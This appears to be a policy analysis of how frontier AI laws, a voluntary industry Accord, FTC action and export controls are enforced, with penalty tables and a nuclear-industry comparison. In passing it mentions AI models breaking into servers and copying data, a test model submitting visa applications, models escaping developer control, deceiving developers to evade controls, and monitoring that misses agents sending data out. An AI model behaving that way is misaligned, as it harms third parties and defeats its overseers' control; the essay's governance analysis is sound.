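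The banks' rule against warning the customer would suit only some reports. A developer suspected of hiding an incident shouldn't hear about the report first, since it could delete the evidence. But if the report is about a flaw in a developer's safeguards, the developer should hear immediately, because only it can fix the flaw.

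## Public enforcers, deadlines and penalties

The last premise is that a public enforcer treats like cases alike. Officials had wide discretion when they restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. A law with published duties, deadlines and penalties should leave less room for favouritism. Four such laws are in force or about to take effect, but they are so new that there has been little enforcement. Most of the evidence therefore comes from their wording, the resources for enforcing them and the experience of older regulators.

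### Who enforces the four laws

In California, only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2026). Developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York divides enforcement between its Attorney General and a new office in its Department of Financial Services (Davis Polk, *New York Joins California*). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives the deadlines and fines.

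Only the Attorney General can enforce Illinois's frontier AI rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the reporting and audit duties the state imposes. The European Commission enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

| Law | Enforcing body | Deadline for reporting an incident | Audit duty | Maximum penalty | Start date | Sources |
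|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, under the voluntary code of practice | None in the Act; the code calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | CSIS; European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Attorney General | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None | $1m per violation | 1 January 2026 | AGORA; Counsel Stack |
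| New York RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate; Davis Polk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 1 January 2027 | Cooley; Latham & Watkins |

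CSIS lists the Illinois deadline as 15 days, probably because it used an earlier version of the bill. Cooley describes the Act as signed.

If a state's attorney general decides not to sue, nobody else can collect these penalties. New York's law explicitly rules out private lawsuits. A single enforcer should bring more consistent cases within a state than many plaintiffs would. But all three attorneys general are elected, and one who treated a popular local employer leniently would face no obvious check.

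California and New York base the size of a fine on the "severity" of the violation but provide no scale for measuring it. New York's new office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It could use that power to publish criteria for the provisions it enforces itself, which would make favouritism easier to spot.

### How much the fines would hurt

Consider two developers, both large enough to owe the full duties. One has yearly revenue of $600 million and the other has $50 billion. The maximum fines would cost them this much:

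| Maximum fine | Developer with $600 million | Developer with $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1m, for one violation in California | 15 hours of revenue | 11 minutes of revenue |
| $3m, for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois | 44 hours of revenue | 32 minutes of revenue |
| 3% of turnover, in the EU | $18m, or 11 days of revenue | $1.5bn, or 11 days of revenue |

A developer that hides an incident might commit three violations in each of California, New York and Illinois, by failing to report it, by breaking the part of its own safety framework that deals with incidents, and by falsely claiming to have followed the framework. California could seek $3 million. If New York and Illinois counted the second and third violations as repeats, each could seek $7 million, bringing the three states' total to $17 million. That is nearly as much as the EU's maximum for the smaller developer, but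 about 1% of its maximum for the larger one.

A court might not count violations this way. The false statement would also be hard to punish, because California and New York excuse a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable at the time.

Even a $17 million fine would not deter a developer that saves $50 million by skipping its safety tests, however likely it is to get caught. The state fines can therefore do little more than encourage large companies to file their paperwork. The EU's maximum fine of $1.5 billion for the larger developer could deter it from skipping the tests if it was reasonably likely to get caught and its rivals also complied.

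The EU's percentage fine deters the smaller developer less. Even if the company were certain to be fined, it would pay $18 million, which is less than the $20 million cost of a programme of safety tests. To deter both companies, the EU would need a minimum much higher than €15 million, or a penalty other than a fine.

### What else a developer could lose

Instead of fining a developer, a regulator could stop it from selling the model. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, which could cost a company with many European customers far more than a fine. The US state laws are weaker. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but none of the newer bills in California, Illinois or New York includes that requirement, according to CSIS.

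New York's law comes closest to requiring a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. But the developer only has to file the statement, and filing doesn't depend on whether its models are safe.

Older regulators rely heavily on permissions they can take away. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews seven American regimes that enforce security standards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke a power plant's licence. A cloud company that falls below federal security standards can lose its authorisation to work with federal agencies. The threat of losing a permission works only if the company values it enough. A power plant can't operate without a licence,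 whereas an AI developer with few government customers might give up its federal contracts rather than comply.

Bad publicity can also deter violations. The US health department publishes a list of medical record breaches that affect more than 500 people, which critics call the "wall of shame". For a listed AI company, a fall in the share price could cost shareholders much more than any state fine. A 1% fall in the value of a $2 trillion company would be a loss of $20 billion, more than 6,000 times New York's largest fine for a single violation.

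California and New York make little use of this. Both exempt incident reports from public-records laws, and their yearly public summaries will contain only anonymised totals. This confidentiality probably makes developers more willing to report. But outsiders won't know which company reported what, or whether the state treated similar companies alike, unless the attorney general sues or someone leaks the report. A state could keep the reports confidential and still publish the outcome of each investigation, with the company's name and the reasons for any fine.

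### What enforcers have done so far

The European Commission has had the longest list of powers since 2 August 2026. It can request documents and information from a developer, evaluate a model itself and impose fines, including for incomplete or misleading answers to its requests. It does not appear to have fined a developer publicly under these rules. This isn't surprising after four months, because a regulator normally asks questions before it penalises anyone, and it need not publish them.

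California has had longer to act, but its Attorney General does not appear to have brought any case under SB 53, even over the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. He may have agreed with OpenAI's reading of its own framework, or his office may still be investigating. The first yearly summary of incident reports, due on 1 January 2027, will at least show whether developers have reported any incidents.

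New York has launched a portal where large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, 2026). The state's new office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT). A spokesperson declined to say how the state would act against a company that failed to register.

The registration form requires a private developer to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, but a listed developer only has to name owners of 50% or more. Before Anthropic listed its shares in November, it would have had to name Amazon and Google. It no longer has to, though its prospectus discloses their stakes. A listed company's other filings will often provide the missing names, but DIGIT would find it easier to compare companies if they all used the same threshold.

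### Are there enough people to enforce the rules?

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, covers more than a million health care providers, insurers and related organisations. Mitch and colleagues report that the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to only 60 at one point, while breaches and complaints increased. Sixty investigators is roughly one for every 17,000 organisations.

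AI enforcers have far fewer companies to watch than health care enforcers do. An office of 20 people could assign at least two to each of the five to ten American companies at the frontier. It could also examine every company each year instead of choosing which to inspect. This should make it easier to treat companies evenly in AI than in health care.

Financial resources are harder to compare. New York's law makes large developers cover the cost of administering it, so DIGIT does not have to rely entirely on the state budget. DIGIT will also work with a new research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate AI systems and help to review companies' frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers, and the larger developer in the example takes in that much in less than ten hours.

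Enforcers also need some of the same scarce experts as auditors, and each state, the Commission and the federal government are now looking for them separately. A shared team of technical experts would help the states reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, though each attorney general would still decide whether to sue.

### What made common standards enforceable elsewhere

The seven regimes in the RAND review also cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, payment cards and companies that handle government secrets. Mitch and colleagues found that all seven had, to some extent, the same four elements: a body with enough authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Regimes with a serious weakness in any of the four tended to achieve less compliance.

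The history of the electricity grid is good evidence that even an industry that wants common standards may need the government to enforce them. An industry group, the North American Electric Reliability Council, ran voluntary standards for years, but some companies did not fully follow them. One careless utility could endanger the whole grid, so the others had a strong interest in making it comply. The group asked for legal powers, and after a huge blackout in 2003, Congress passed a law in 2005 that made the standards enforceable.

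Companies also tend to overstate their own compliance. The Defense Department used to let contractors certify their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. In 2019, auditors found that a sample of contractors had not consistently put the required controls in place, and some lacked multifactor authentication. The department now requires independent assessments for many contracts. The health department likewise found widespread violations when it began to audit organisations that had previously assessed themselves.

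California and New York rely mostly on what developers report, so they should expect similar gaps. Illinois's audits could help all three states, because developers have nearly the same duties in each. But the audits don't start until 2028, and California and New York would need to see the results.

Independent checks can also fail. In the payment card industry, some scanning tools missed known security holes, and companies with serious weaknesses still received certificates. An enforcer therefore needs to test the auditors' tools as well as the companies.

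Regulators in these industries rarely punish a first offence. They usually give the company a plan and a deadline for fixing the problem, and save penalties for serious, repeated or wilful violations. This makes sense when the main aim is to make companies safer. But two companies could get very different deadlines for the same problem if officials negotiate each plan in private. Publishing the usual deadline for each kind of problem would limit these differences.

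The review is a limited guide to AI. It concerns security, such as preventing theft and sabotage, and an inspector can check a lock or a password system more easily than a model's ability to escape human control. There was also too little public data to show which regimes had produced the best security, so the review is stronger evidence about how enforcement fails than about which design works best.

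### One incident, several duties

A developer that operates in all four jurisdictions may have to report the same incident several times. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control in March 2027 and causes a death. By noon on 1 March, staff have good reason to believe the model was responsible, and by 8 March they are sure.

The developer must tell DIGIT, and both the emergency agency and the Attorney General in Illinois, by noon on 4 March. The EU's code allows ten days to report a death, so the Commission would need a report by 11 March if the ten days run from the first date. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so the deadline is 16 March if discovery means having good reason to believe it occurred, or 23 March if it means being sure.

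These duties are inconvenient, but a developer can meet all of them by sending everyone a report by 4 March. A more serious difference is that an incident may count in one place and not in another. In California and New York, a "critical safety incident" has to be one of the following:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters that results in death or injury;
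- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

If a model under test broke into a stranger's server and copied some data, but nobody was hurt, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it in California or New York. The EU's code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, which might cover this case. The intrusions by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026 were roughly like this, so California's law probably didn't require the companies to report them. The legislature would have to widen the definition of a reportable incident to require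 such reports, because more inspectors wouldn't change what the law covers.

If an equivalent federal reporting rule is ever adopted, New York, like California, may let developers follow it instead of the state's own. A company that chose this option in New York would still have to send DIGIT a copy of each report at the same time. California's law has no such requirement, so its office might have to ask federal officials what had happened in California.

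Sharing reports between governments would make it easier to catch a developer that gave them conflicting accounts. New York's office may pass reports to other government bodies. California's law permits sharing with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but it isn't obvious that this includes an agency in New York.

### Should federal law override state law?

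The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). By July 2026, legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills. The Trump administration wants Congress to pass a light national law that would pre-empt, or override, state rules the administration considers burdensome.

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it, according to CSIS. The administration has since planned to withhold some federal AI funding from states with strict AI laws. Its task force for challenging those laws has to persuade judges, because an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. In the meantime, a developer facing a state fine could make the same arguments in its defence.

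The case for pre-emption is that a company should not have to follow dozens of conflicting laws. That could become a real problem, but the number of bills exaggerates it, because many concern other subjects, such as hiring software, deepfakes and chatbots, and most bills never become law. California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has copied much of this template and barred its cities from regulating AI, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

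When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Springfield Business Journal reported. A federal law that removed the state duties without replacing them would make enforcement more uniform only by leaving fewer duties to enforce.

Different state rules also don't necessarily treat companies differently. If Illinois requires a yearly audit, the rule applies to every large developer operating there, including all the leading American developers, since they offer their models nationwide. The main drawback is extra work, rather than an advantage for one rival over another. Pre-emption would do more for even treatment if state attorneys general differed widely on whom to sue, but there is no record yet to show whether they do.

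### Who should be able to stop a model?

Anthropic's draft federal bill and a blueprint from the advocacy group ARI differ on this question. Under Anthropic's bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., according to Baker Botts. All other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend models. The judge could halt a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control.

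This would make it much harder for officials to single out a company. In June, the Commerce Department would have had to present its evidence against Fable 5, and Anthropic could have argued in court that other companies' models could do the same things. Sending every case to judges in one city should also produce more consistent decisions. Anthropic has an interest in such a rule because the government restricted it, but the rule would protect its rivals equally.

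The bill relies on a judge to weigh disputed technical evidence quickly enough, because a model that was helping someone plan an attack might stay online until the judge decided. It also relies on the Commerce Department learning about the danger in time. Outside evaluators registered with the department would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, so timely warning depends heavily on how good and independent they are.

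ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would let named senior officials order a developer to halt or recall a model immediately, without first going to court. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The government issued its June order against Anthropic on a Friday evening, so under this rule it would have had to go to court by the following Monday to keep the order in force.

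ARI also wants the government to do much more before an emergency. A federal regulator would set minimum safety standards and raise them over time, so developers could no longer write their own. Government examiners would test models and inspect each company continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Private auditors might help later, but the government would still judge whether a company's framework was good enough.

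This assumes that the government can hire enough experts and keep the standards current. The RAND review gives some reason to doubt the second part. The Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants no longer found it relevant. Standards written by the electricity industry, meanwhile, left out some of the best practices of a leading standards body. ARI would have the regulator consult both developers and independent researchers but make the decision itself, which seems a reasonable way to limit both problems.

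Neither plan guarantees that the enforcer would be independent of the president. Anthropic's bill relies on the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June order, and ARI would allow that department to run its system too. ARI's rules on rotating examiners and restricting job moves would protect the regulator from the companies' influence, but not from the White House's. In both plans, the main protection against political favouritism is the courts, which can stop officials from acting on weak evidence but can't easily make them act against a company they prefer to leave alone.

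Under ARI's blueprint, states could fill some of that gap by keeping stricter laws and suing under them. Anthropic's bill would override some state duties, so a developer with allies in the federal government might face less risk of enforcement. ARI's system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Congress let the authority for the chemical-plant rules lapse in 2023, and the agency responsible can no longer enforce them.

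## Voluntary commitments and executive discretion

Anthropic's and ARI's plans both need Congress to act, and President Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. For now, the federal government relies on developers' promises and officials' existing powers. Developers could still be treated roughly equally if all the leading ones made the same promises and faced similar consequences for breaking them.

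### The Accord and its deadlines

Six executives signed the one-page Accord with Trump on 29 September 2026: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They committed their companies to four layers of control, which National Law Review describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and the chance that a model gets into computer systems in unintended ways.
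2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from both and makes sure the company acts on them.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others signed, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Both companies build models and rent computing to other developers. Their signatures would have covered only their own models, because none of the four layers deals with what a cloud supplier's customers do.

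The Accord has no penalties, and at first it had no dates. On 3 December officials met the six companies and agreed on some, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Ask the company to name the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Read the announcement |
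| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have a board committee review compliance | Only if the company reports on the meeting |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. It does make a company that does nothing easier to spot. But auditors may start work a month before their clients have any standards to audit against. A company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day will have only a month before its board review, so the first reviews will probably confirm little more than that the company has hired an auditor.

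### The case for a voluntary agreement

Semafor and Politico reported that Zuckerberg had the idea for the Accord around the time of a state dinner the week before the signing, then circulated a draft with help from Huang and administration officials. Both relied on unnamed sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. If they are right, the Accord went from idea to signature in about a week. Illinois is the only state to require independent audits, and its requirement doesn't take effect until 2028.

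A short text is also easy to adapt. National Law Review argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed instructions for building a model. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the White House's AI task force, expects rules to develop through dialogue with the companies. He points to the risk models that financial regulators worked out with banks, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The comparison supports his approach less than it seems to, because those regulators could penalise the banks if the talks failed.

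The Accord's best feature may be that it was accepted by people who disagreed about an industry-wide slowdown. Amodei wanted one and Zuckerberg had implied two weeks earlier that it was unnecessary, but both agreed to outside audits. Zuckerberg called the agreement "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to" and, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. A stricter text might have had fewer signatures, leaving the developers that did sign with less assurance about their rivals.

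Even the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, published a post by Londono (2026), *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which called the framework "in many ways a positive step".

The text allows for tougher rules later: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." A year of voluntary audits could show legislators which checks are useful, but it could also give them a reason to wait. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took the signing to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

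### What the Accord leaves open

Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The Accord doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent or how auditors should test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance, so it may benefit if the government sets qualifications for auditors, but the question is a good one. Six companies have to hire auditors within four weeks of agreeing to the deadline, and few people can do the work.

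The companies don't have to publish what the auditors find. Suppose auditors at two developers discover that the monitoring software doesn't detect AI agents that send data outside the company. The first developer stops using the agents until it has fixed the software. The second schedules the repair for next year, and its board committee accepts the plan. Both can say they follow the Accord because each has an auditor, an internal team and a committee, and nobody outside would know that one of them took the problem more seriously.

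Nobody is assigned to decide whether a company has complied with the Accord. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on carrying it out, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. They can ask companies what they have done, but no published document gives them the power to see an audit report or declare a breach. Trump has said the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

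The working group could fix part of this without Congress. It could ask all six companies the same questions about their auditors, such as how much they pay them and which systems the auditors can enter, and publish the answers side by side. A company could refuse to answer, but the published comparison would show that it had refused.

### Federal Trade Commission action against broken promises

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences once a company repeats it to the public. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably and matters to the consumer's decision, according to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026). The FTC's proposed statement isn't binding and concerns AI companies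 that secretly slant their models' answers, but the same test would apply to safety claims. According to National Law Review's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026), the FTC considers AI products subject to Section 5 like any others.

Suppose a developer advertises that an independent auditor confirmed that its controls work, when the auditor actually found a serious fault. The FTC would have a good case, because someone deciding whether to let the model manage their email could well rely on that claim. The FTC would have a much weaker case against a developer that promised "robust" controls and turned out to have mediocre ones. A case over a missed board review would be even harder to make, since the companies only said they would aim for it and few people consider board reviews when choosing a chatbot.

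This kind of enforcement is uneven by design, because it holds each company to its own statements. Google would break a promise under the Accord if it hired no auditor, but Amazon would not. A company worried about the FTC can protect itself by saying less, as developers can under California's law. The first sanction is also mild, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It instead seeks an order, with fines if the company breaks it.

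The FTC may already be moving in this direction. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others one day after the Accord's signing. In *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026), the consultant Brinsa says the investigation could turn voluntary safety statements into evidence. Clayton has said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

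However, the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do and concentrates on false claims, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. The administration has told it to review whether older investigations burden innovation too much. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the president's task force and leads its law enforcement committee. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* also reports that he doubts the leading developers' motives. Those doubts might make him investigate more thoroughly, but a company that hadn't asked for regulation or an antitrust exemption could attract less of his attention.

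### The unpublished framework for reviewing models

The Accord is public, but the administration does not plan to publish a separate framework it finished two months earlier, under which the government can review powerful models before their release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials presented the framework at the White House on 4 August to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, which agreed to take part.

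One important part is public, because it comes from Trump's June order. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, and the government may classify the tests behind that decision. Most of the rest comes from press reports and people who would not give their names:

- Only a handful of companies were in the room for the briefing on the framework, according to one person familiar with it.
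- The framework reportedly covers models that are closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. The same person said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".
- Developers can reportedly hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to ready as possible. Officials from several agencies would run the review.
- Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, according to people familiar with the process.

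Smaller developers and those that release open-weight models complain that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Others think exclusion from review helps companies catch up because they face fewer obstacles. Both could be right, since a startup with an open-weight model might release it a month sooner than a larger rival but then lose a hospital's business because it has no review to show. Some companies that work with open weights don't even know whether they could submit a model for review.

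The undefined criteria would be a problem even if the framework were fully voluntary. If officials tell one developer that its new model is state-of-the-art and tell a rival that its equally capable model isn't, the first developer loses up to a month and has no written definition on which to base an objection. The government has a reasonable motive for keeping its test questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass them, but it doesn't need to hide how it defines the models it tests.

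A review might also burden some developers more than others. During the 30 days, the government would hold the model in a high-security environment, and Axios reported that employees would have limited access to it. If that limit applies to the developer's own staff, as Nolan thinks it might, a company that uses its unreleased models to write most of its code would lose much more than one that doesn't, so it would be less willing to volunteer them.

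Both supporters and opponents of strict regulation have criticised the secrecy. ARI, which favours strict federal standards, objected that only tech companies would know the contents of "the rulebook for ensuring they don't endanger the public". Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put oversight under civilian control, wants an agency that the public can see and question to do that work.

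### Export controls against uncooperative companies

The government's strongest sanction, export controls, doesn't depend on either agreement. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reported an October interview in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a vice chair of the task force, said such controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. The June suspension of two Anthropic models showed how quickly an export-control order could take a product off the market.

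In *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, Stan (2026) reports several reasons Michael gave for this view. Michael sees nothing new in the method, because the United States has long limited exports of encryption and foreigners' access to some technologies. He also said the executive branch can act fast. In his account, Anthropic refused to withdraw a model that users could jailbreak and was under export controls within two hours. He added that the public could count on the president to act with urgency "should there ever be a real issue".

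Speed is a serious argument for executive discretion, because a court may be too slow in an emergency. Officials also can't list every danger in advance. A credible threat might even make the Accord work better, because signatories would face a large loss for breaking promises they could otherwise break without consequence.

The encryption precedent supports Michael less than he suggests, because the encryption rule rested on a specific number and there is no such number for an AI model's safeguards. For much of the 1990s, American companies could fairly easily export mass-market software with 40-bit encryption keys, while software with longer keys generally needed a licence. Many people thought the limit was foolish, but every company could look it up, and the same limit applied to all.

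The Cato Institute's main objection is to executive discretion. No threshold defines when a company has failed, and the government doesn't have to publish its reasons or offer an appeal. Cato warns that a president could punish a company for producing a chatbot he considers "too woke" and call it a safety decision. It also argues that companies may have agreed to supposedly voluntary commitments because they feared the consequences of refusing.

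Cato slightly overstates the problem when it says a company cannot challenge such an order in court, since Anthropic's August win against the Pentagon rested on constitutional grounds. But the Export Control Reform Act, the likely basis for the June order, exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules for judicial review of federal agencies. A company would therefore depend largely on constitutional arguments and might lose months of sales before a judge ruled.

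"Cooperation" is also a poor trigger for a safety sanction, because it depends on how a company treats officials rather than how dangerous its models are. Suppose good internal controls cost a developer $200 million a year and a suspension would cost $2 billion. A developer on good terms with the government puts its chance of suspension for weak controls at 5%, so it expects to lose $100 million and skips the controls. A rival on bad terms puts its chance at 40%, so it expects to lose $800 million and pays for them, which leaves the developer on good terms with the more dangerous models.

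Michael's position shows how this risk could arise. He is responsible for the government's relations with the developers and for how they report incidents. He also works for the Pentagon, which is in a dispute with Anthropic, and he said in the same interview that the company's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion. He may well handle Anthropic's reports fairly, but a developer in such a dispute has a reason to tell him as little as possible.

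The task force's first action was more even-handed. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) includes a State Department spokesman's account of an Anthropic test model submitting visa applications. The task force's leaders then warned every company that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But they announced no federal deadline for notification, so a company can't know when its report becomes late. New York, by contrast, will give developers 72 hours.

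The task force reportedly proposes in its charter to examine whether developers should have a legal duty to report breaches, hacks and attempts to get round safeguards. It adopted the charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The period ends on 12 February 2027.

The administration could also limit its own discretion without waiting for Congress. It could publish the conditions for an export-control order, promise to give its reasons in writing and, except in emergencies, test rivals' models for the same fault before restricting any one of them. A later president could withdraw these limits just as easily, but while they were in place, companies and courts could compare decisions with them.

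### How self-regulation worked for nuclear power

The best precedent for the Accord is probably the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

INPO's main tool is peer inspection. Roughly every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants spends a couple of weeks watching people work at a plant, then rates it. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but it shares them among the industry's chief executives, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face the others whose businesses it endangers.

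Companies face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Federal law also requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's liability insurance covers. Each company therefore has a direct financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants.

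INPO sometimes needed the regulator's power to close a plant before an owner would listen. It had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment of its recovery plans, and the company's top executives soon left.

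The industry's record improved. American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and around 90% by the early 2000s. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a sign that something has gone wrong, fell from about seven per reactor a year to less than one. These gains weren't all due to INPO, because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and owners had a commercial reason to keep their reactors running. Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC still missed severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

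AI has only some of the conditions that helped INPO:

| Condition | Nuclear power | Frontier AI under the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every operator | Six companies, without Microsoft, Amazon or any foreign developer |
| Inspectors | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | Auditors that each company chooses |
| Comparison | Chief executives see each other's ratings | Companies meet on standards but need not share findings |
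| Shared costs | Mutual insurance and joint payments after a large accident | No comparable arrangement |
| Competition | Most utilities had local monopolies | Companies compete for the same customers |
| Regulator | The NRC licenses every plant and keeps inspectors there | No federal licence, but officials can threaten export controls |

Competition may be the hardest difference to overcome. In 1979 a power company in Ohio could lend an engineer to a plant in Georgia without losing customers. If Google lent a safety researcher to inspect OpenAI, the researcher might learn how OpenAI trains its next model, and if OpenAI were suspended, some of its customers would move to Google. A permanent body with its own staff would avoid much of this problem, though it would need money from the companies and strict confidentiality rules.

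The developers share some of the nuclear industry's fear that one accident could hurt every company in the industry. The attack on Hugging Face brought investigations and calls for regulation that affected OpenAI's rivals too. But a disaster at one AI company might also help a competitor that customers considered safer, while nuclear plants in the 1980s rarely stood to gain from an accident at another plant.

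The signatories could create some of the missing conditions without an act of Congress. They could give their boards' audit reports to a common body that would rate all the signatories on one scale and show every chief executive the results. They could also buy insurance together and charge more to members with poor ratings. The ratings would be hard to keep anonymous with only six members, which is an advantage for this purpose.

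It would be much harder to find an equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for AI. In 1987, a plant owner knew that the NRC could close an unsafe reactor and that it applied the same published regulations to every other owner. AI developers today know that the government can take a model off the market, but no comparable rule specifies when. A developer that thinks officials will punish it for being unpopular, however good its ratings are, has less reason to spend money on improving them.
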